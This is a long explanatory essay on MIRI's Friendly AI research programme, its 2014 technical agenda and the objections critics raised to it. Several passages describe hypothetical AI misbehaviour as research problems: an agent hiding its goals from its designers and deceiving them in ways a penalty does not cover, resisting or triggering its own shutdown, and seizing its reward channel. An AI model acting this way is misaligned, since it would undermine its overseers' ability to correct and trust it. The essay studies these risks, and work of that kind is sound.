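# Could early Friendly AI research succeed? The programmes, the objections and the evidence

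## Friendly AI research and what it would mean for it to succeed

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an advanced artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people and stay good as the machine grows more capable. Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For many years the institute held that people would need a theory of such a machine before anyone built one, and it tried to produce that theory. Critics doubted that it could, or that the result would matter. The name has dropped out of use, and researchers have spoken of "AI alignment" since about 2015, according to *Friendly artificial intelligence*, a reference entry on the web forum LessWrong.

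### The basic terms

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Both sides in this dispute usually meant something stronger. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky understood the institute to be using the term for a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was explaining why he would not recommend the institute.

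A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as large as possible. Because actions have uncertain results, the agent compares their averages. For each action, it multiplies the number of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. For example, it would choose an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, over a certain 4. Anything the rule leaves out does not affect the total, however much people care about it.

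*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a short example of how an AI can end up with the wrong goal. Designers train an AI to make people smile, but training gives it a utility function that some arrangement of smiling shapes can satisfy. While the AI is weak, it may score highest by telling jokes and doing favours, as the designers hoped. Once it has enough power over matter, it scores highest by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI has maximised its function accurately, but the function is wrong. Watching its behaviour while it was weak might not have revealed the mistake, because the right function and the wrong one may lead to the same acts during that period.

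Friendly AI (FAI) theory would let designers know, before running an advanced AI, that its goals are safe. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that "Friendliness is the end; FAI theory is the means." He split the work into three problems: keeping a goal fixed while the machine rewrites its own code, choosing something good for the machine to do, and framing a goal that does not destroy humanity by default. He called the third problem the hard part.

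Karnofsky's summary of the argument connects these terms. Somebody may build an AGI within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, and it will be powerful enough to reshape the world without people being able to stop it. Its function therefore has to agree reasonably well with what people want. Few possible functions do, because what people value is a tiny part of what a function could reward. So somebody has to work out a theory for choosing the function, and then either build the machine with it or publish the theory for others to use. Karnofsky thought that this argument skipped important steps, and most of the objections in the literature are to one or another of its steps.

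### The institute from 2000 to 2016

By the institute's own account (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to AI safety around 2003.

The first design document, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (15 June 2001), defined Friendly AI by behaviour, as actions that benefit people and do not harm them, taken by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. *What is Friendly AI?*, an introductory article from May 2001, had defined it more simply as an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity. Yudkowsky ruled out any design that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, since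 such a design would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so safety would depend on getting its goals right.

Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful in 2001. Sceptics often told a story about an AI that is asked to settle a famous mathematical conjecture, turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story works because everyone who hears it already knows the behaviour is unfriendly. He argued that if designers could build an AI that fully understood the complexity behind that judgement, they might not need to compromise on the design at all.

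In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better. If a man asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in the sense Yudkowsky cared about, the man wants box B. The AI would extend this reasoning to humanity's wishes in general and act where the extended wishes agree. If they proved too chaotic to work out, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

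From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mainly tried to build communities of people concerned with risks to human survival and with better reasoning, and theory was only part of its work. Karnofsky's notes from a 2011 interview with staff list two planned books on rationality, a fellows programme, conference papers and an annual event called the Singularity Summit, at a total cost of roughly $500,000 a year. The notes describe Friendliness theory as groundwork for later work. One of its main questions was how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal. Seven years earlier, Yudkowsky had called that problem relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint.

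The institute soon shifted to full-time research. In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California at Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google met for a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection, which MIRI (2013) later counted as its first. The institute then handed the Summit to Singularity University and its rationality work to the Center for Applied Rationality. It took its present name on 30 January 2013, and MIRI (2013) described the change in its activities as a move to "a singular focus on research".

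*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the technical agenda for agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals well. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda (MIRI, 2016), on machine learning systems, which acquire their abilities from data instead of from rules written by hand. Half of the research team, three people, moved to it for at least a year. The agenda, published in July, listed eight research areas, and MIRI promised to spend about half of its time on it (*New paper*, 2016). From 2017 the institute put its main effort into another, engineering-heavy line of research, and since 2023 it has prioritised policy and public communication.

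### The main critics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed in 2001 that machines should learn their values from human expressions of happiness, and he disputed Yudkowsky's account of how such learning would fail. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AI would be friendly. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, wrote warm praise that appeared at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, but by 2006 he was writing about how the world's complexity limits any such guarantee. Karnofsky thought the institute's plan would increase the danger, and he preferred software that advises people over software that acts. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who both had ties to the institute, also raised doubts.

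It is harder to call Christiano and Daniel Dewey opponents. Christiano had taken part in the 2012 workshop and later researched how to train AI on human judgements. Dewey worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the institute's research in 2016 with Christiano among its advisers. He spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safer AI. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about the institute's work.

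### Four questions inside "is it tractable?"

People who ask whether Friendly AI research is tractable may be asking any of the following:

1. Can anyone solve the stated problems at all?
2. Can the available people solve them in time, before somebody builds the machine?
3. Would the solutions apply to the machines that developers actually build?
4. Would safety fail without the solutions, given the alternatives?

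The four tests are this reference's own way of sorting the objections. Neither the institute nor its critics used them, and the word "tractable" obscured the differences between them. Soares and Fallenstein, for instance, called a problem tractable if it was concrete and allowed immediate progress. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on next, but it is much weaker than the first test, because researchers can make a little progress on a problem every year without ever solving it.

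The second test depends on how many people are working and how long they have, so a problem that is soluble in principle can still fail it. The institute's spending had grown to $1.65 million by 2015, and Nate Soares, then its director, told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and supporting staff. Both the budget and the team were small for an attempt to lay the foundations for general intelligence. How much that matters depends on when such machines arrive, which nobody knew. Soares and Fallenstein declined to guess, and held that the work would help whether the machines came in ten years or in a hundred. By autumn 2023, the median answer in a poll of most of the institute's researchers was nine years to AGI, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported growing pessimism about whether humanity would solve the problem in time.

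A result called AIXI shows how work can pass the first test and fail the third. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described it in 2000 as the solution to a precisely stated problem. An agent and its environment take turns, with the agent writing an output and the environment sending back an input that carries a reward. The agent has to collect as much reward as it can without knowing beforehand what the environment is. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a candidate environment. It gives a program *n* bits long a starting weight of about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so simpler candidates count for more. It then drops the candidates that the inputs contradict and picks the output with the highest expected reward across the rest.

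That fully answers the problem Hutter posed, but no computer can run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Soares and Fallenstein pointed to a second gap, which more computing power would not close. Hutter's problem puts the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by inputs and outputs, whereas a real machine is part of the world it acts on. Somebody can unplug it, and it can reach the channel through which its reward arrives. Soares and Fallenstein expected agents that score well on this kind of problem to seize that channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

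AIXI can still be useful despite this. Soares and Fallenstein compared it to chess, where nobody can build the full tree of possible games, but the idea of searching a tree gave programmers the concepts they needed to write practical chess programs. So a fair version of the third test is whether an idea carries over in some approximate form to the machines that people build. That is much harder to judge than whether a proof is correct, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a given theorem passes.

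The fourth test is whether other work would make the theory unnecessary. Karnofsky argued that an AGI which only works out and displays options could help people think through the whole problem, and so make earlier work on Friendliness theory moot. If he was right, the theory could be sound, finished on schedule and applicable, and still not have been needed. The institute had considered a version of this problem. Soares and Fallenstein left out problems that ordinary AI research would probably solve anyway, or that people could safely hand over to AI systems. They had no comparable filter for the third test, and simply expected that their problems would face "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system".

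The research has to pass all four tests to be what keeps an advanced AI safe. Someone who gave it an even chance at each test, assuming it had passed the earlier ones, would put its overall chance at about 6 per cent. With stakes this high, that might still justify the expense, although in the 2011 interview Karnofsky rejected arguments that rest on very small probabilities, and the institute's staff agreed with him. Failing the fourth test is a matter of degree, because a theory that isn't strictly necessary for safety could still make it more likely.

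The tests of success are linked through the timing of AGI. If AGI arrives early, there is less time to develop the theory, and AGI is more likely to come from methods developers already use, which the theory may not fit. With both problems in mind, Open Philanthropy's advisers judged in 2016 that agent foundations research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. If AGI arrives late, both problems ease, but alternative approaches have longer to mature.

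Critics and supporters often addressed different tests. One of Karnofsky's major objections in 2012 was that even the best team probably could not design a safe utility function, which concerns the first test. Another was his case for tools, which concerns the fourth. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* dealt only with tools, and he acknowledged at the start that this was one of many subjects Karnofsky had raised. Even if the reply was entirely right about tools, it left open whether anyone could design a safe utility function.

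## The supporters' case that understanding must come before building

In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed a design for a complete Friendly AI. By 2014 the institute had moved on to a list of basic questions that it thought nobody could yet answer. Its reason for doing the work was still that people who do not understand why a very powerful machine would be safe have no good grounds for switching it on.

### From a design to a list of open problems

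In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described an AI with one top-level goal, Friendliness. Every other goal, including improving its own code, had value only as a means to that one. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to make mistakes in describing Friendliness, so he wanted the AI to treat their description as a guess and whatever they told it as evidence about the right answer. If they said they had made a mistake, it would have a reason to accept the correction, just as it would accept evidence that it had misjudged a fact. It would also consider how it had come to have its goals, so it could recognise a typing error in its code as an error.

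*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed one possible goal for a Friendly AI, which was to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought better, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would track how uncertain its prediction was, how much those wishes conflicted, and how hard the result would be to explain to people as they are now. It would need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow future than to prevent something. Yudkowsky also suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome in advance and could stop it.

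Neither document explained how to program such a machine. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute, discussed its strategy with Karnofsky and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic). In the transcript MIRI released, Yudkowsky said coherent extrapolated volition had already been set aside because it was too difficult to work on at the time. He expected about 10 per cent of the work to go into the rule by which an AI arrives at its goals, and the other 90 per cent into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as the AI improved itself.

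That estimate helps to explain why the institute turned to general questions about reasoning. Earlier that year, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) had played down the danger of bad people building AI. MIRI worried more that nobody, whatever their intentions, knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences. The institute therefore put research ahead of trying to stop anyone from building AI.

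### The three parts of the 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda covers highly reliable agent design, tolerance of human error, and value specification. Highly reliable agent design takes up the most space because it produced the most questions researchers could start on immediately. They acknowledged that some of the agenda sounded more like general AI theory than safety research, and that a more intuitive list might have given more weight to constraining AI or teaching it values.

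Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the need for theory with an experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board that had only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that when the stakes are so high, even extensive testing and a feeling that the system will keep working are not enough, and that designers should know exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and exactly why it will solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular system will work until it exists, but researchers can try to state the problem beforehand.

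**Highly reliable agent design** starts from the difference between AIXI, which is separate from its environment, and a real agent, which is part of its own world. Without that separation, nobody knows which possible worlds the agent should consider, how it should favour the simpler ones, or how to score its performance. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of naturalized induction. They discuss it alongside ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to in the agent's model of the world. Suppose the goal is to produce diamond, which the designers have defined by an arrangement of atoms. If the agent comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, it may be unclear what in its new model counts as an atom.

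Decision theory is the study of how to choose the best available action. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and pick the one with the best result. But a deterministic program will take only one action, so somebody has to define what "would happen" if it took another. This is a problem when such a program plays against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and so favours betrayal, even though the copy is bound to make the same move. It is also unclear what counts as a copy. The other program might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

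Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that logic already settles but that take too much computation to work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing an elaborate contraption that sends a ball down one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can represent someone who does not know which contraption is in the box. But it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot represent someone who has the full plans and still cannot work out where the ball will go. Any machine that tries to predict what a complicated program will do is in the same position as the person with the plans.

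Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explained how decision theory and logical uncertainty fit together. He described a function that takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the world will be if the AI takes it. The whole AI problem, in this account, is to find an action that makes the number large. Decision theory is supposed to identify the right function, and a theory of logical uncertainty is supposed to guide the search when nobody can compute the function in full. Soares was worried because nobody knew how to do either properly, even in principle.

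Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how an AI can judge a successor smarter than itself. The AI cannot predict everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be smarter, so it has to judge the successor in more general terms. Soares and Fallenstein compare checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with checking an artificial general that has to run an entire war. When researchers model this kind of trust in formal logic, they run into the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent formal reasoner cannot prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy.

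Tolerance of human error matters because designers will make mistakes, and an agent has a default incentive to keep its present goals even if they are wrong. Penalising deception does not remove this incentive, so the agent would look for ways to mislead people that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent with no reason to deceive. As a small test case, they posed the shutdown problem, which is to write preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to keep others from pressing it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed utility indifference, which would let the agent switch preferences on demand without wanting to cause or prevent the switch, but Soares and Fallenstein considered his technique only a partial solution. They also asked how to give an agent an incentive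 to have little effect on the world. A small effect is hard to define because the agent's own memory is a physical object and anything it tells its programmers may change what they do.

**Value specification** means giving the agent the right goals. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that looks for a cure for cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. An AI clever enough to understand what its operators meant might still not do it, just as people use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction. The AI has to be designed both to learn its operators' intentions and to act on them.

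Examples may not teach those intentions reliably. Like the AI trained to make people smile, one that learns from examples of happy people may come to favour human-shaped machines that mimic happiness. So the AI needs a way to notice which distinctions its examples leave open, and to ask about them. It also needs a model of its operators from which it can extract their preferences, even as the model becomes more accurate. Soares and Fallenstein also asked how to act when uncertain about morality itself, a question they thought still belonged mostly to philosophy.

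Supporters thought people could start building before they had solved all of this. Early advanced systems could do some of the research, provided that people could trust it. But an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers cannot safely take over the work of removing that incentive, so supporters wanted people to solve at least that problem first.

### Why the theory could not wait

The institute's publications gave many reasons for doing this research, and outsiders found it hard to see which ones carried the weight. After long discussions with its staff, Dewey set out in 2017 the version of the argument that he found most convincing:

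1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to give the AI catastrophically wrong goals.
4. Designers who lack such an account will therefore probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, so the right way to begin is to develop one.

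The first step makes the rest urgent, because if it were false, people could correct a mistake after seeing it. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the institute, gave the usual reason for believing it, which is that a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than people that they could not stop it from achieving its goals.

Soares and Fallenstein thought developers might not need the theory to build a powerful machine, which is a reply to the objection to the second step that developers will pick it up along the way. Causal reasoning leads to bad decisions in cases like the game against a copy, but it may still be good enough to support a smarter-than-human AI. Soares also did not think that an AI built from rules of thumb would avoid the underlying problems. He wrote in 2016 that if the rules approximate an ideal method that would fail, the approximation will probably fail too.

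Soares called Dewey's argument a decent summary, but he corrected the third step. He did not think AGI code had to be free of bugs, or come with a literal proof of safety, to be worth running. Any large piece of software has plenty of trivial faults. He thought a system with a seriously flawed design would most likely not work, though it might also go wrong so obviously that its developers would know not to release it. In his view, if a safety-conscious team failed, it would probably be because it could not build AGI at all, or because it could see that the AI had the wrong goals but could not fix them in a reasonable time.

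Soares worried about mistakes that look small early in the design but later make the system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero character rather than store the text's length at the start. If a program gets the end of the text wrong, it can read or overwrite memory that it should not touch. Decades later, this is still a major source of security holes.

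The corrected argument is more plausible than Dewey's version and makes a weaker claim. It no longer depends on every small error being dangerous, only on there being some that are easy to make early and hard to undo. The example of C supports this, but programmers have lived with C's mistake for fifty years by finding the holes and patching them. To show that such a mistake would lead to catastrophe, the argument still depends on its first step, that people will be unable to intervene.

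Soares also gave less weight than Dewey to dangers that nobody has thought of. The institute's side of the discussion listed kinds of failure it thought people could foresee: an AI might push its solutions to extremes, pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, as in the example of the smiles, or have an incentive to mislead its programmers. The institute expected a better understanding of how AI systems reason to help with many of these failures together, and did not match each research problem to a particular one.

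Yudkowsky wanted the most rigour in the parts of a Friendly AI that choose actions, and above all in those that control how the AI changes itself. If the designers began with those parts, they would have freedom elsewhere. In the 2013 conversation, Amodei asked whether a vision system trained by statistical methods would already be unsafe inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to use one, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and it made no decisions about what to do. He was similarly relaxed about a component that searches for proofs, because a checker can confirm a proof regardless of where it came from. But he doubted that designers who built a powerful system first could add Friendliness afterwards. For the same reason, he had never had much hope of handing the institute's results to an unconcerned AGI project at the last moment.

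### The risk from a billion changes

Yudkowsky's strongest reason for rigour in those parts was a calculation about repeated self-modification. It lies behind the informal proposal in Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which presented his work with Herreshoff on AIs that approve the construction of similar AIs with the same goals. Suppose an AI makes *n* changes to its own code, each change has an independent chance *p* of corrupting its goals, and nothing repairs the damage. The goals survive one change with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *p* this is roughly e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. Yudkowsky's usual example was a billion changes, which gives the following results:

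| Chance of corruption per change | Expected corruptions | Chance that the goals survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1,000 | about 10<sup>−434</sup> |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1 | about 37% |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.001 | about 99.9% |

If each change carries a one-in-a-million risk of corruption, corruption is practically certain over a billion changes. For a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it, the risk per change, *p*, has to be about 10<sup>−11</sup> or less.

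Ordinary testing cannot establish a rate that low. After *N* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that it is below 10<sup>−11</sup> would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. In the online debate, one critic replied that statistics can deliver enormous confidence from modest samples. That is true of averages. About 1.2 million independent samples are enough to find the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with less than a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of error. But knowing a failure rate to within 0.01 is little help when it has to be below 10<sup>−11</sup>. For the critic's reply to work, the problem would need some further structure that statistical methods could exploit.

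Another difficulty would remain however many trials were run. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that if he drew from a barrel a thousand times without a failure, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel. He would not extend that trust to a superintelligence, because it would act in circumstances that the tests had not covered.

If the AI accepts a change only when it can prove that the change preserves its goals, every approval rests on the same axioms, so the risk does not accumulate from one change to the next. If the axioms have a chance *q* of being false, the goals survive with probability of about 1 − *q*, whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion. Yudkowsky had in mind proofs about the AI's own reasoning, which runs on a computer chip that is far more predictable than its surroundings. He did not think the AI could prove theorems about everything in the outside world, or that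 this approach would make it perfectly safe.

The arithmetic is sound, but the near-certainty of failure depends on its assumptions. One is that *p* stays the same at every step, but it could fall. One critic gave the example of risks that fall from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001 and so on, which add up to less than 2 per cent however long the series runs. Even if the risk falls more slowly, so that at step *i* it is 0.01 divided by *i*, the goals have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving a billion steps.

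Defenders of the argument asked what would make the risk fall. Other people or weaker AIs might solve the remaining problems for the machine, but it would need a lot of help and might improve too quickly to receive it. The AI might use its growing abilities to check its changes more carefully, but only if it already had a reason to preserve its original goals. An AI that accepted a fixed risk of 10<sup>−10</sup> per change would have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping its goals intact through a billion changes, but only a 37 per cent chance through ten billion.

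The failures may not be independent, either, since a design may contain one flaw that spoils many changes, or no such flaw. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is one in a million, and putting that into the formula gives almost no chance of survival. The true chance is 50 per cent, because half of the possible designs never fail. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he spoke of a *conditionally* independent chance of failure, which means independent once the design is fixed. But then the calculation shows only that a design with even a tiny recurring flaw is almost certain to fail. It does not show how likely an informal design is to have such a flaw.

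Yudkowsky replied that people badly underestimate the likelihood of failure. Somebody who is content with a design that seems to have a 40 per cent chance of working, he argued, will never examine it closely enough to discover that its real chance is about zero. Early success would not settle the matter, because a short run of changes without an error can rule out only common flaws. Ten such changes are strong evidence against a flaw that appears half the time, since it would stay hidden through all ten only once in 1,024 tries. They are almost no evidence against a flaw that appears once in a million changes, which is still practically certain to appear within a billion.

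Critics also objected that somebody might find a bug in the first version of an AI and fix it in a later one, or that a half-finished AI might still turn out well enough as it learned more about its purpose. Defenders replied that both were much less likely if the AI was modifying itself, because the bug might be in the code that determines what counts as a bug. Even if the AI learned what its designers intended, it might treat that as just another fact, like the mass of the Moon, and not change what it pursued.

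In the MIRI conversation, Yudkowsky explained this as a difference between beliefs and values. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can detect. If something alters a tenth of its utility function, the other nine-tenths get no such signal because, in his words, "reality doesn't bite back". Steinhardt asked why this would still hold for an AI that has the right rule for working out its values. Such an AI would infer its particular goals from evidence, much as it infers facts, so errors about its goals might be as correctable as errors about facts. Yudkowsky accepted that designers could build an AI whose goals depend on what it learns, but said they would have to code that explicitly. The exchange suggests that repair may be possible in principle, and it makes the safety of the rule itself more important.

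Engineers can also protect stored information with digital error correction and redundancy. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a report on whether AGI could make institutions extremely stable, considers both methods for preserving complex goals. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its goals and, after every change, restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption at each change, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. The goals then have about a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes, with no proof about the content of the changes. This works well against random damage, but it doesn't help if the designers put the same mistake into all three copies, or if a change alters how the AI interprets the stored goals without altering the goals themselves. These two problems are closer to the errors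 that worried the institute.

Finally, the argument assumes an AI that changes itself a great many times. If it made only a thousand changes, each with a one-in-a-million risk of altering its goals, the goals would stay intact 99.9 per cent of the time. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI self-improvement is substantially less likely than people currently assume. The earlier debate included a similar idea, that a mind that cared about its goals might decline to make a billion changes if it could not be confident enough that they would preserve those goals. That would avoid the compounding risk, but only for an AI that is already cautious and can tell when its confidence is too low.

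### What the institute counted as progress

None of this proves that the problems in the 2014 agenda were the right place to start, and Yudkowsky did not say it did. The *Tiling Agents* work used first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, which he thought a poor fit for most of the real world. He admitted that nobody could be sure solving its puzzles would help with realistic AIs. People able to build a Friendly AI might resolve the Löbian obstacle along the way, but he thought that anyone who could not solve even the simplified problem must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

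One critic asked why the institute had chosen this model of self-modification over others, such as treating the Chinese economy as a self-improving system, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules after each game. With so many possible models, the critic thought work on any one of them had only a tiny chance of mattering. Yudkowsky replied that he would have welcomed a paper showing how one economy could build another and keep the same underlying prices. He argued that somebody has to write down a first model so that other people can state exactly what it fails to do. If someone had listed five important properties missing from his own model, he would have considered that a success that justified the whole effort. AIXI had helped him in the same way, by letting him state precisely what he thought was wrong with it.

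Yudkowsky set out this view of progress in a 2016 email, written before Open Philanthropy's reviewers assessed the institute's papers. Soares published extracts with his comments. Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. At first, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Then somebody recognises that utility indifference is an open problem. Researchers may later solve it for an AI with unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that works with whatever machine learning methods developers use. Yudkowsky thought Armstrong's original proposal had completely failed but still counted it as a lot of progress, because a student who knows why it failed will not make the same mistake.

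On this view, most of the benefit comes from stating problems clearly enough that people can see they are unsolved. Yudkowsky expected the techniques eventually used in a safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, which a reviewer might think obvious. He compared them to causal models, whose central idea is simple even though the computer scientist Judea Pearl had to prove many complicated things about it. When one of the institute's own solutions looked hard, he took that as a sign that its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they did not yet understand. He did not expect the complicated parts to carry over to real AIs.

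This is a reasonable description of how a young field develops, and a reason not to judge the institute by the difficulty of its theorems. It also makes the programme hard to judge from outside, since a failed proposal can count as progress and a successful one may look trivial. Soares recognised this difficulty. The choice of puzzles depended on mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to convey to Open Philanthropy's staff, and he hoped that people could judge those intuitions more objectively as the institute built a record of solving its problems or failing to.

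## The objection that safety cannot be proved in advance

Yudkowsky argued that if an AI proved each change to itself safe before making it, the only risk would be that its axioms were false, whereas without proof every change would bring a new risk. Critics thought this single risk was very large once it included everything else the designers had to get right before switching the machine on.

### A bet without feedback

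In 2012 Karnofsky presented his first objection as a thought experiment in which the institute has built a machine vastly more intelligent than people. The institute has a formal argument that the machine's utility function is Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. The institute switches the machine on. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

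He admitted that he had no tight argument for this, but he could name several places where an error might hide:

- The proof itself may be wrong.
- The formal definition may not capture the values that the programmers had in mind.
- The definition may capture those values exactly, and the values may be catastrophic in a way that nobody foresaw.
- The utility function may be safe while the AI's model of the world is flawed, for example in its starting assumptions or in how it matches observations to predictions. Such a flaw might not show until the AI had substantially changed its surroundings.

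If these four errors were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 44 per cent chance for the chance of at least one to exceed 90 per cent. At 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one would be about 34 per cent. So Karnofsky's figure requires errors to be common even after an extraordinary amount of checking, and it requires the checkers to tend to miss the same ones. If each of the 100 checkers independently had an even chance of noticing a given error, the chance that all would miss it would be less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

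Shared blind spots are plausible here, though. A reviewer can check whether each line of a proof follows from the one before, but has no similar way to check whether a definition of human welfare has left something out. People usually discover such omissions by trying a plan and seeing what happens. Karnofsky's main intuition was that complex plans usually fail without that feedback, and he described the institute's plan as "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiment to test the theory first.

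Muehlhauser (2012), then the institute's director, did not dispute the difficulty and gave more reasons for pessimism in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic model of the world. The best researchers alive might not be clever enough, or might prefer an AI that made them rulers of the universe. The idea of Friendly AI might even be incoherent, since the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible but nothing shows that an agent can stably optimise the world for a fixed set of preferences. He argued that not trying would be worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain.

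That is a good reply if the only alternative is near-certain disaster. Someone who expects a 99 per cent chance of disaster without the theory and 90 per cent with it should want the theory, because it makes survival ten times as likely. But the reply is no reason to switch on a machine that has a 90 per cent chance of causing disaster if people can wait or build something safer. Karnofsky thought they could build tools, and Muehlhauser recognised that this first objection therefore depended on the second, about tool AI.

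### The comparison with cryptography

Karnofsky took his main illustration from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography. Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe, and that the proof or its definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. He pointed out that this happens often in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to write such proofs and what they should define. He expected Friendliness to be harder to prove than security, and did not think researchers would have decades to improve their methods.

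MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives examples of both failures. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new type of digital signature with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily break it. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had noticed.

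The other example is more instructive because the proof was correct. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published an encryption method that uses a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The sender turns the message into a number, squares it, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. To recover the message, the receiver has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could do this without knowing the primes could use the same method to find them. That would mean factoring *n*, which seems to be extremely hard if *n* is large enough, so breaking the encryption should be extremely hard too.

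Ron Rivest, another cryptographer, soon noticed that an attacker could find the secret primes by tricking the receiver into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Take *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the receiver cannot tell which one the attacker started from. If the receiver's machine answers 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22 and finds the largest number that divides both 22 and 77. That number is 11, one of the secret primes, and the attacker can now read every message. An answer of 45 would reveal the 7 in the same way. The other two answers would reveal nothing, but the attacker could try again with a different number.

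Rabin's theorem is still true, but it applies to an attacker who only intercepts messages, and real attackers can do more. The attack and the proof both use the fact that square roots reveal the factors. Other attackers have used the error messages a system sends back, or the electricity a computer draws while it decrypts.

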